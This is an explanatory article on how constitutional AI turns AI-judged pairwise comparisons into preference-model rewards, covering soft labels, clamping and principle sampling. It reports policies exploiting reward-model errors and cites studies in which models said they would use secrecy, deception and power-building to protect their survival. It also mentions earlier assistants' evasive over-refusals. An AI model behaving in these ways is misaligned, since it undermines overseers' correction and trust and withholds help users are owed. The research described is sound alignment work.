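# AI-judged comparisons in constitutional AI, and how they differ from rubric grading

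## What does the reinforcement-learning stage of constitutional AI do?

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful behaviour. Developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model applies them to the outputs of the model being trained. Earlier methods used paid human raters for this work. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

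In the first, supervised stage of constitutional AI, a model rewrites its own harmful answers, and developers use the rewrites as training data. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a judge model reads two responses to the same prompt, together with one principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, which can score any single response. The assistant then learns by trial and error to write responses that score highly. This second stage follows the older procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that a model chooses between the responses instead of a person.

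### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses, and a preference model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two practical reasons for collecting comparisons. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and there is rarely a single correct response for a model to imitate when the goal is a quality such as politeness or harmlessness.

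Anthropic had published its own RLHF pipeline eight months before constitutional AI, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, which researchers call red teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest as simple wins. The labels were noisy, with Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers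 only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

A pile of past choices cannot by itself reward a new response, because nobody has compared the new response with anything. The preference model fills that gap. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, and it learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry rule, a model of paired contests from 1952:

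P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(score of B − score of A), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the rule by assuming that each response has a positive strength and that B beats A with probability equal to B's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score turns that fraction into the sigmoid above. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the leader a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

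Training then adjusts the preference model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log sigmoid(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The loss is about 0.13 if the model already scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, which leads to a much larger correction.

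The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. Still, the trained preference model takes a prompt and a single response and returns a single number, which is what reinforcement learning requires.

In the RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues compared score gaps with crowdworkers' choices to test whether the gaps can be read as probabilities. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data matched the predicted rates very well, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Accuracy fell when both responses were good.

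### Elo ratings

Papers on RLHF and constitutional AI often report people's preferences among the finished models as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Crowdworkers talk to two models at once and pick the better response at each turn, and the researchers use these choices to fit a rating to each model. A model's predicted win rate against an opponent is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the model's rating minus its opponent's.

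This is the Bradley-Terry rule in other units. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling (2023)* notes that Elo's original chess system of the late 1950s assumed normally distributed strengths, while modern versions mostly use Bradley-Terry. Setting the two win-rate formulas equal gives the conversion:

Elo gap = 400 × score gap / ln 10 ≈ 174 × score gap

A 400-point gap thus corresponds to odds of ten to one. *ArtifactArena (2026)*, a benchmark that rates what models build, states this for its own ratings.

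| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring side wins | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 2.3 | 91% | 400 |

As with preference-model scores, only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so a score of 0 doesn't mean a model is bad. In some of their charts, Bai and colleagues set the starting model of a training run to zero and measured later versions from there. Converting to Elo puts the preference model's predictions and people's actual choices on one scale, which makes it easy to see when they differ.

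### The reward and the drift penalty

In the last step of RLHF, the policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Most early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

The trouble is that the preference model only approximates what people want. A policy that pursues its score without restraint may drift far from its starting point and, as Liu and colleagues put it, exploit weaknesses of the reward model rather than genuinely improve. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

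reward = preference-model score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares the probability the policy gives its own responses with the probability the starting model gives them, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model.

The penalty's effect depends on λ, and in Anthropic's runs it was very small. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 in the RLHF paper. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference in score raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 52.5%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

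The same paper reports a direct test for over-optimisation, which means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward rises while real quality falls. The researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the held-out one did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the model it was trained against. Larger preference models were less prone to this than small ones. The researchers acknowledge that two preference models trained on similar data can share the same errors, so the test probably understates the problem. These results are relevant to constitutional AI because its reinforcement-learning runs reused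 the RLHF paper's settings.

### The supervised stage

Constitutional AI begins with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, which tends to comply with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to critique its answer for harmful content and rewrite it accordingly. The model mentions invasion of privacy in its critique and advises against the idea in its new answer. Bai and colleagues sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites to produce a model they call SL-CAI. They also included the helpful model's answers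 to ordinary requests in the training data, to keep SL-CAI useful.

The supervised stage comes first because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes. If the policy almost never declined harmful requests, the judge would mostly compare one harmful answer with another, and a good answer might take a long time to appear by chance. Fine-tuning on the rewrites moves the policy near the wanted behaviour from the start, so reinforcement learning needs less exploration and takes less time. The fine-tuned model, SL-CAI, also writes the response pairs that the judge compares, so the preference model learns from text similar to what the policy will produce, at least early in training.

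Crowdworkers found SL-CAI, the model produced by the supervised stage alone, less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained by ordinary RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What AI feedback replaces, and why

The second stage is the same as RLHF, except that a judge model replaces the crowdworkers who compare pairs of responses for harmlessness. The judge answers a multiple-choice question about each pair. People still label the helpfulness comparisons. The preference model in the constitutional AI paper was trained on 182,831 comparisons labelled by the judge and 135,296 labelled by people. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts. The authors say they don't aim to remove human supervision, but want to make it more effective.

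Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for RLHF in which a model supplies some or all of the labels. The term comes from the same paper, and Lambert describes constitutional AI as the example that started the wider field. A developer can use RLAIF without a constitution, for instance by asking a model which of two summaries is better.

One of Bai and colleagues' four motives was to scale supervision. AI systems already match or exceed people at some tasks, and a small amount of careful human oversight could go further if models did most of the checking. They say this depends on the supervising model keeping pace in ability with the model it supervises and remaining aligned with human intentions. They also concede that automating the judgements could obscure how decisions are made.

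Another motive was to get rid of the evasive answers that the researchers' earlier assistant gave. Some policies from the RLHF project recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The RLHF paper traces much of this to the data. Because red-teaming workers picked the more harmful response, the preference model learned from their labels what to avoid, but very little about what a thoughtful reply to a bad request looks like. A flat "I can't answer that" was easy to learn, and it was hard for another reply to score higher on harmlessness. Constitutional AI was meant to produce an assistant that still declines to help with unethical requests but always explains its objection.

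They also wanted the training goals to be legible. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read through and summarize, while sixteen principles fit on a page. The gain is real but partial, because the labels also depend on how the judge interprets each principle, and the authors chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way.

The remaining motive was speed, since changing the objective in RLHF means collecting new labels from people, whereas in constitutional AI the developers can edit a principle and run the judge again. AI labels have also turned out to be much cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. At those prices, the harmlessness comparisons in the constitutional AI paper would cost upwards of $180,000 from people and under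 $2,000 from a model.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but a mistake that the judge makes every time passes into the preference model and from there into the policy.

### Pairwise comparison and pointwise rubric grading

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The judge sees both responses together and does not have to rate either one. In constitutional AI, a written principle defines "better" for each comparison.

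In pointwise rubric grading, the judge sees one response at a time and checks it against a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry different weights. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the response includes exactly five distinct artifacts, and another is that its language stimulates curiosity. The results on the criteria are then combined into a score for that response.

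## How does the judge's choice between two responses become a reward?

We can follow one comparison from the judge's choice to the policy's reward using the wifi prompt from Bai and colleagues' constitutional AI paper, with two responses and some numbers invented for illustration.

### What the judge reads

The prompt is a request for help hacking into the neighbour's wifi. SL-CAI, the model from the supervised stage, answers it twice. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the two answers can differ a lot. Suppose response A is a bare refusal, "I can't help with that." Response B also refuses, but it explains that using someone's network without permission invades their privacy and may break the law, and it suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password.

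The developers draw one of 16 principles at random, a step that makes the preference model's scores more robust. The supervised stage has its own list of 16, which ask for critiques and rewrites, whereas each of these asks for a choice. Suppose the draw falls on the principle that asks which response is less harmful and tells the judge to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The judge's prompt then contains, in this order:

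1. several worked examples of the labelling task, each with its own randomly drawn principle and a prewritten conversation and pair of responses
2. the conversation so far, here the request about the wifi
3. the principle
4. the two responses, marked (A) and (B)
5. the unfinished sentence "The answer is:"

In the main version of the method, the judge is a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. This is why the prompt ends with "The answer is:". After several worked examples in the same format, the most natural continuation is one of the options. The judge can only favor one response over the other, more or less strongly, and cannot indicate that both are fine or that both are terrible.

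In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the same layout to train preference models to discourage traits such as a stated desire for power. They wrote four principles for each trait and again drew one at random for each question.

### From log-probabilities to a soft label

The judge doesn't have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the developers read off the probabilities of the two options. Models usually report these as natural logarithms. Suppose the judge gives option A a log-probability of −1.9 and option B a log-probability of −0.8. Raising e to those powers gives a probability of about 0.15 for A and 0.45 for B. The remaining 0.40 belongs to continuations that name neither option, and the developers discard it by rescaling the two numbers so that they add up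 to 1:

P(B is better) = 0.45 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.75

This 0.75 is the soft label for the comparison. A hard label would record only that B won, as a 1.

A quicker way to get 0.75 is to apply the sigmoid function to the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is 1.1. The preference model also predicts a winner by applying a sigmoid to the difference between its two scores, so a preference model that matched this label exactly would score B higher than A by the same 1.1 points.

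In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google obtained their labels in nearly the same way, using the log-probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". They considered using the judge's written answer, or recording only which response won, but preferred the probabilities because they carry more information. They also describe training a preference model on such labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.

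The extra information helps only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the judge gives an option 75%, that option is the better one about 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected good calibration because earlier research at Anthropic had found it on multiple-choice questions. They tested the judge on comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using conversations they had written and responses they had ranked themselves, and found its probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated". This test is weaker evidence about the training labels, because two SL-CAI responses to the same prompt are probably more alike than the test responses were, and nobody had ranked them in advance.

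### The comparisons in the training set

The judge labelled one pair of responses for each red-teaming prompt, and these pairs made up about 57% of the training comparisons. People had labelled the rest for helpfulness.

The two kinds of label differ in form as well as in origin. The human labels are hard, because Anthropic's RLHF procedure counts each human choice simply as a win. A single preference model learns from both kinds, so its scores for the wifi responses can also depend on what crowdworkers liked in answers to ordinary requests. Response B might score higher as a result, since it offers the user something useful.

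### How one label moves two scores

Anthropic's preference models score a single piece of text, taking the score from its final token. This design comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes essentially the same one.

To train on the wifi comparison, the developers run the preference model twice, once on the prompt followed by response A and once on the prompt followed by response B. Kundu and colleagues state that the model scores each response independently. Neither run includes the principle. The judge compared A with B under one instruction, but the preference model's scores have to work on average across all the instructions in the draw.

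The two scores meet only in the loss. Write y for the label and p for the preference model's predicted probability that B wins, which is sigmoid(score of B − score of A). Then:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If y is 1, the second term is zero and the loss is −log p, the ordinary RLHF loss. If y is 0.75, the comparison counts as three-quarters of a win for B and one-quarter of a win for A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences. The input is the difference between the two scores, and the output is a probability of winning.

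The size of each correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), and after the terms cancel, a very simple expression is left:

slope = p − y

Suppose that, partway through training, the preference model scores B 0.2 points higher than A. It then predicts that B wins with probability 0.55. With the soft label, the slope is 0.55 − 0.75 = −0.20. With a hard label, it is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, which is more than twice as steep. Both slopes are negative, so widening the gap would reduce the loss, and training raises B's score and lowers A's.

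The soft label also keeps the gap from growing indefinitely. The slope reaches zero at a gap of 1.10, where the model predicts 0.75. If the gap overshoots to 2, the model predicts 0.88, the slope becomes +0.13, and training pulls the scores back together. With the hard label, the slope is still −0.25 at a gap of 1.10 and −0.12 at a gap of 2. It shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1.

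*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers RLHF for image generators, gives another way to understand the stopping point. The loss equals the KL divergence between the labelled and predicted probabilities plus the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is. Training can reduce only the divergence. The loss on the wifi comparison falls from about 0.65 at a gap of 0.2 to 0.56 at the ideal gap of 1.10, and the remaining 0.56 is entropy that comes from the judge's doubt.

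### Soft labels and hard labels

A hard label can harm training because it always pushes the preference model to widen the gap between the two responses' scores. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a target of 1 can be reached only at an infinite gap, which makes training prone to overfitting, and that a response people only slightly prefer should have a target well below 1. When two responses are nearly equal, the preference model may produce a huge gap by relying on an incidental difference in wording.

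RLHF still routinely uses hard labels from people, and this works partly because people disagree. If 75 of 100 crowdworkers prefer an answer like B to an answer like A, their labels are 75 ones and 25 zeros. These average 0.75, so the pushes in the two directions balance at a gap of 1.10, just as they do with the soft label. If a single judge leans 75% towards B in all 100 cases, rounding produces 100 ones, and the labels no longer show how close the choice was. Drawing principles at random restores some of this variety to the AI labels, though there is no reason to expect exactly the right amount.

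Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones when the judge did not reason before answering, and they suspect that good calibration is the reason. The comparison appears in a short list of changes that seemed to help "qualitatively", with no Elo ratings for models trained on each kind of label, no preference-model accuracies, and no count of training runs. It is best read as the researchers' impression after looking at samples. The impression agrees with the mathematics, but other developers can't use it to predict how much the change would help.

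*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested a related question more directly. It used Google's PaLM 2-L to produce soft labels and rounded the same ratings to make hard labels, so both sets came from the same judge. Its methods, which use the soft labels to take a weighted geometric average, consistently outperformed methods that use hard labels. The gains were larger on datasets with more moderately confident labels, as one would expect, since rounding 0.7 up to 1 changes a label far more than rounding 0.98 does. These results are limited evidence about constitutional AI for two reasons. The experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. The winning methods also beat "conservative" variants of the standard losses, so part of the gain comes from the particular way they use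 the soft labels.

### When the judge reasons before answering

Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before it chooses, known as chain-of-thought prompting. For this they replaced the pretrained judge with the helpful RLHF model, which writes better reasoning. They rephrased the question as a conversation and began the judge's reply with "Let's think step-by-step".

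The worked examples for this version include handwritten reasoning that illustrates what the researchers wanted from a comparison. In one example, the user wants a numbered outline for an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire. Neither response is harmful, so the preferred response is the one that follows the formatting instructions. In another, the user asks how to drug someone, and both responses supply information. According to the reasoning, both are bad, but the one that at least mentions that the practice is illegal is better. The label from this second comparison would record only which response won, so the preference model could not learn from that label alone that the winning response was harmful.

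Reasoning causes a problem for soft labels because it usually ends by naming a winner. Once the judge has written that option B is the best response, "B" is almost certain to come next. In the wifi example, the same judge that gave B 0.75 without reasoning might give it 0.98 afterwards, or 0.02 if the reasoning happened to favour A. The judge's uncertainty may remain, but much of it now appears as variation between samples of its reasoning, which a single sample doesn't reveal.

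*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this effect in newer judges. It used the standard deviation of a judge's probability distribution over possible verdicts, which in a choice between two responses is 0.5 for a judge that is evenly split and 0 for one with no doubt. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known preferred answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.002 when it reasoned first. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.318 to 0.215. Reasoning narrowed the spread in every setting tested, though by very different amounts.

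GPT-4o's label of 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.43, so it was close to certain about most pairs even without reasoning. A developer who reads soft labels from such a judge may get nearly hard labels. The advice to use soft labels comes from experiments with a pretrained judge and may be less useful for a confident chat model.

One remedy is to sample several lines of reasoning and average the results. If four out of five samples favor B, the average is about 0.8. Bai and colleagues averaged five samples when they tested the judge's accuracy, which improved it slightly further. The paper doesn't describe using this method for training labels, which would have required generating five pieces of reasoning for each of the 182,831 comparisons.

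Another remedy is to train the judge to state its uncertainty. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the judge writes its probability as a number in its answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for probabilities that match labels from a stronger model, with a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence. To evaluate the judge, the researchers collected ten annotations on each of 1,000 prompts and compared its probabilities with the observed preference rates. This takes much more work than reading two log-probabilities, but it doesn't rely on the judge's next-token probabilities to express doubt.

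### Clamping

Bai and colleagues chose a cruder fix, which was to clamp the labels. They replaced any probability above an upper limit with that limit, and any probability below a lower limit with the lower limit. With limits of 0.40 and 0.60, a label of 0.98 becomes 0.60 and a label of 0.02 becomes 0.40.

The change from 0.98 to 0.60 has a much larger effect than it might seem, because the gap that matches a label grows quickly as the label approaches 1. The table shows this gap for several labels, its equivalent in Elo points, and the slope of the loss when the preference model's current gap is 0.2.

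| Label for B | Where it comes from | Matching score gap | Elo gap | Slope at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Reasoning, clamped to 40–60% | 0.41 | 70 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | No reasoning, soft label | 1.10 | 191 | −0.20 |
| 0.80 | Reasoning, clamped to 20–80% | 1.39 | 241 | −0.25 |
| 0.98 | Reasoning, unclamped | 3.89 | 676 | −0.43 |
| 1 | Hard label | No finite gap | None | −0.45 |

An unclamped label of 0.98 affects the preference model's training almost as strongly as a hard label does. To match it, the model has to score the two responses 676 Elo points apart, which in chess would be a very one-sided match. After clamping to 40–60%, a gap of 70 points is enough.

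Clamping also discards information. Labels of 0.61 and 0.999 both become 0.60. Nearly all the labels from a reasoning judge start out close to 0 or 1, so nearly all of them end up at exactly 0.40 or 0.60. The clamped labels still record which response won but not how clearly, so they are in effect hard labels that express a much weaker preference.

The preference model can recover some of the lost detail from how often similar responses win. Suppose responses like B beat responses like A 75% of the time. After clamping, the average label is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55, which corresponds to a gap of 0.20. If they win 98% of the time, the average is 0.596 and the gap is 0.39. Clamping preserves the order of the gaps but shrinks the larger one more. The second gap is about twice the first, whereas without clamping the gaps would be 1.10 and 3.89, a ratio of about three and a half.

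Bai and colleagues report that without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. They don't offer a mechanism, but one possible explanation is that a policy gains much more from pushing a response from good to overwhelmingly preferred if the scores keep climbing steeply than if they flatten out.

The drift penalty also matters more when the gaps are smaller. With the settings constitutional AI reused from the RLHF paper, the penalty was typically below 0.1 points. A penalty of 0.1 is under 3% of a 3.89-point gap but about a quarter of a 0.41-point gap. Clamping could therefore have restrained the policy in a second way, by increasing the penalty's relative weight, although the constitutional AI paper includes no test of this.

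The researchers found that clamping at 20–80% "slightly improved results" and that 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for the main chain-of-thought results. As with soft and hard labels, they report no numbers. They also don't mention trying a narrower range, so 40–60% may not be the best choice. Narrowing the range must stop helping at some point, because a range of 50–50% would give every comparison the same label and teach the preference model nothing about harmlessness.

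### One response, one reward

When reinforcement learning begins, the judge's work is finished, and only the preference model scores what the policy writes.

Suppose the trained preference model scores response A at −0.3 and response B at 0.8, matching the gap of 1.10 from the soft label. The policy then receives the wifi prompt and writes a new response, C, which declines and offers to help the user set up a hotspot on their own phone. The preference model scores C at 1.2, so the policy's reward is 1.2 minus the penalty. This calculation doesn't compare C with A or B, and it doesn't use any principle directly. The constitution influences the reward only through what the preference model learned from earlier comparisons.

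In constitutional AI, the judge compares pairs of responses to label the data, but the reward is pointwise. During training, the policy receives one number for each response, as it would from a rubric grader.

The policy trained on all the prompts from the comparison data, plus another 491,142 red-teaming prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts that a model had generated. About three-quarters of the resulting 1.28 million prompts therefore had no pair of responses in the comparison data. The preference model can still reward answers to these prompts because it needs only one response and has learned from comparisons on other prompts. However, it can also score those answers wrongly, and no judge checks the scores.

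The reward is pointwise, but it is meaningful only relative to other responses to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 for C means that the preference model ranks C above A and B. It doesn't mean that C is good in itself, or that it is better than a cooking answer with a score of 0.9. This usually does little harm to the policy, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including the one Lee and colleagues used, subtract a baseline (an estimate of the expected reward) before adjusting the policy. A baseline that varies by prompt removes most of any shift in score shared by all responses to that prompt.

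Bai and colleagues also didn't have to use the raw score as the reward. In the RLHF paper, they write that there is "no good reason" to do so, and that they did it for simplicity because earlier work had. They suspected that penalising bad responses more heavily might improve the policy's worst outputs. The score is convenient for predicting which response wins a comparison, but that doesn't mean an assistant should maximise its average.

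Compressing comparisons into single scores can also lose information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of preferences that run in a circle, which can happen when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose a judge prefers A to B because A is safer, B to C because B is more polite, and C to A because C is more useful, each with a label of 0.75. Each label corresponds to a lead of 1.10 points. But if A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10, then A must lead C by 2.20, while the third label puts C ahead of A by 1.10. The preference model fits these labels best by giving all three responses the same score and predicting 50% every time, which loses three fairly clear preferences. Principles with different emphases could in theory produce circles like this, but the constitutional AI data could never show one directly, because it contains only one pair for each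 prompt.

Some researchers have built models that score pairs of responses instead of single ones. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) learns from soft or hard labels with a loss of the same form, and it can represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But to score a new response, developers have to choose another response to compare it with, and the reward depends on that choice. The constitutional AI design avoids this by accepting the limitation of one fixed score per response.

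A rubric grader is usually given the written criteria each time it scores a response. In constitutional AI, the principles affect the reward only indirectly, through past comparisons and a preference model that has generalised from them. Lee and colleagues tested an arrangement in between, in which a judge scores each response directly, without a preference model. In an experiment comparing constitutional AI with rubric grading, both policies therefore receive pointwise rewards, and any difference in the results has to come from how the labels were made or from the preference model that was trained on them and produces the reward.

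## How do the wording and sampling of principles change the labels?

The label on a pair of responses depends partly on which of Bai and colleagues' 16 principles is randomly chosen for the judge's prompt.

### The 16 comparison principles

Most of the principles are general instructions to choose the less harmful or more ethical response. Some name particular harms. Three mention racism and sexism, one mentions illegal or immoral activity, and one favors the response that is "more age-appropriate, and more family-friendly". Others are mainly about manner. Two favor a friendly or cordial answer without mentioning harm, and another favors the response closest to what a peaceful, wise person like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say.

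The researchers also included warnings about tone in three principles. One covers responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and the other two cover accusatory and condescending answers. They tried this wording because over-trained policies could respond too harshly to harmful prompts. They report that it seemed to help, but they give no measurement.

The list of principles has no weights or order of priority, but it has near-duplicates, such as two principles for choosing the most helpful, honest and harmless response. A quality that appears in several principles therefore influences the labels more than a quality that appears in only one.

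### Drawing one principle for each comparison

Take the wifi example again, and suppose the judge's answer varies with the principle. With 12 of the principles it gives response B a probability of 0.9, and with the other four it gives 0.3. The expected label is:

(12 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 16 = 0.75

But the judge labels each pair only once, so the label is either 0.9 or 0.3. The preference model does the averaging later, when it trains on many similar pairs. About three-quarters of those pairs push it towards a score gap of 2.20 in favour of answers like B, and the rest push it towards a gap of 0.85 in favour of the other answer. Its prediction settles at a probability of 0.75, which is a gap of 1.10. This is smaller than 1.44, the weighted average of the two gaps, because the model averages the probabilities and not the gaps.

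This works only if the dataset contains enough similar pairs. For an unusual request, the preference model may have only one label to learn from, and what it learns then depends on which principle was sampled.

The label also doesn't record which principles would have favored the other response. For one pair, the judge might give the same response a probability of 0.75 under every principle. For another, 12 principles might fully favor one response and 4 the other. Both pairs lead to the same expected label and the same score gap, but in the first the judge is mildly uncertain, while in the second the constitution contains a conflict that its writers might want to resolve.

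When a principle is drawn at random for each comparison, the expected label is an average across all the principles, so the majority can consistently outweigh a minority. Suppose one response lectures the user and another declines briefly and politely. The lecture gets a label of 0.7 under the 13 principles without a tone warning and 0.2 under the three with one. Its expected label is 0.61, so it is still preferred. With these invented numbers, seven of the 16 principles would need a tone warning for the polite response to be preferred. The three actual principles with a warning would have been used in about 34,000 of the 182,831 comparisons.

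Bai and colleagues say that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model "notably more robust" than using the same principle for every label, but they don't define robustness or give figures. One plausible reason for the improvement is that the preference model cannot rely on the quirks of a single wording. The nearest measurement comes from the supervised stage, where they varied the number of critique principles and found no significant effect on the harmlessness of the rewrites. They expected a longer list to produce more diverse behaviour, but did not measure this.

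An alternative is to ask the judge about every principle for every pair and average the answers. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this might produce better data but left it to later work because of the computing cost. The original dataset would have needed about 2.9 million judgements instead of 182,831. At Lambert's 2026 price for AI labels, they would cost under $30,000, so cost is a weaker objection now than in 2023.

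### Specific and general principles

Kundu and colleagues tested directly how wording changes what a preference model learns. They studied a problem that ordinary harmlessness training can miss. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, a model trained only for helpfulness listed secrecy, deception and force. The researchers claim only that models produce such statements and that developers may want to discourage them, not that models have desires.

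One constitution targeted five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on a personal identity. Each trait had four principles and nearly 20,000 questions. A pretrained judge with 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, a rough measure of its size) labelled one pair of responses to each question. Under one of the power principles, for example, the judge had to choose which response showed "less of a desire for power and control".

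Specific principles can still conflict. One of the identity principles favours the response that shows greater belief in the continuity of identity, while another favours the response that avoids implying that an AI system has a persistent identity. These seem to favour opposite responses, so choosing between them at random would give similar pairs conflicting labels.

The other constitution had nine principles, all variations on doing what is best for humanity. One principle was to choose the response that a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Kundu and colleagues had the judge relabel the same pairs of responses with these principles, then trained a second preference model on the new labels. This humanity model differed from the trait model only in the principles used, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the principles. Kundu and colleagues also trained a broad humanity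 model on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

The researchers then tested the preference models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 examples, about traits such as a stated desire for power. They counted how often each model scored the harmless answer above the risky one. The humanity models nearly matched the trait model on some traits but were slightly worse on average. They did worst on insistence on self-identity, where they scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely linked to the good of humanity, which would make it harder for a general principle to cover.

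The general wording worked better for judging ordinary harmfulness. Both humanity models beat the trait model on a test of 500 pairs of responses on which four crowdworkers had agreed. The broad humanity model also beat a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the trait models grew larger, their specific principles made them better at spotting the five traits, but they became less accurate on this test.

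### The jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters

Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes, from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters. Performance on the trait questions jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters rather than rising steadily with size. The 52-billion trait model already did well on questions about the desire for survival and reasonably well on power and risk-seeking, but it did worse on the other traits. The humanity principles seemed effective only at 175 billion.

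The same 175-billion-parameter judge supplied the labels for every model size, so the jump reflects how much a preference model can learn from a fixed set of labels. A smaller model may learn to recognise obvious wording about survival but miss what thousands of judgements about humanity's interests have in common. The researchers tested no sizes between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show where the change happens or how sudden it is. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to ability across generations of models, and a newer model might need far fewer.

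### Reinforcement learning on a general principle

To see what these labels do to a policy, Kundu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning three times. Each run started from the same partly trained helpful model, used the same prompts and lasted 500 steps. Half the prompts were ordinary requests, a quarter were red-teaming prompts and a quarter concerned the traits. The rewards came from different preference models:

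- **Humanity only:** 97,706 comparisons labelled with the humanity principles.
- **Humanity plus helpfulness:** the same comparisons and an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons.
- **Standard constitutional AI:** human helpfulness comparisons and an equal number of harmlessness comparisons, which a reasoning judge had labelled with the original principles.

The researchers tested the policies on 65 questions that the fully trained helpful model had repeatedly answered badly. Responses from both humanity policies showed much less interest in power and survival than those from the standard policy. On the question about protecting something essential to its survival, the standard policy's median response still suggested hiding it, making alliances and building power. The response from the policy trained on humanity and helpfulness labels rejected deceptive or harmful actions. The trait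 preference model scored the responses, so these results show agreement with the trait principles but not necessarily with human judgement.

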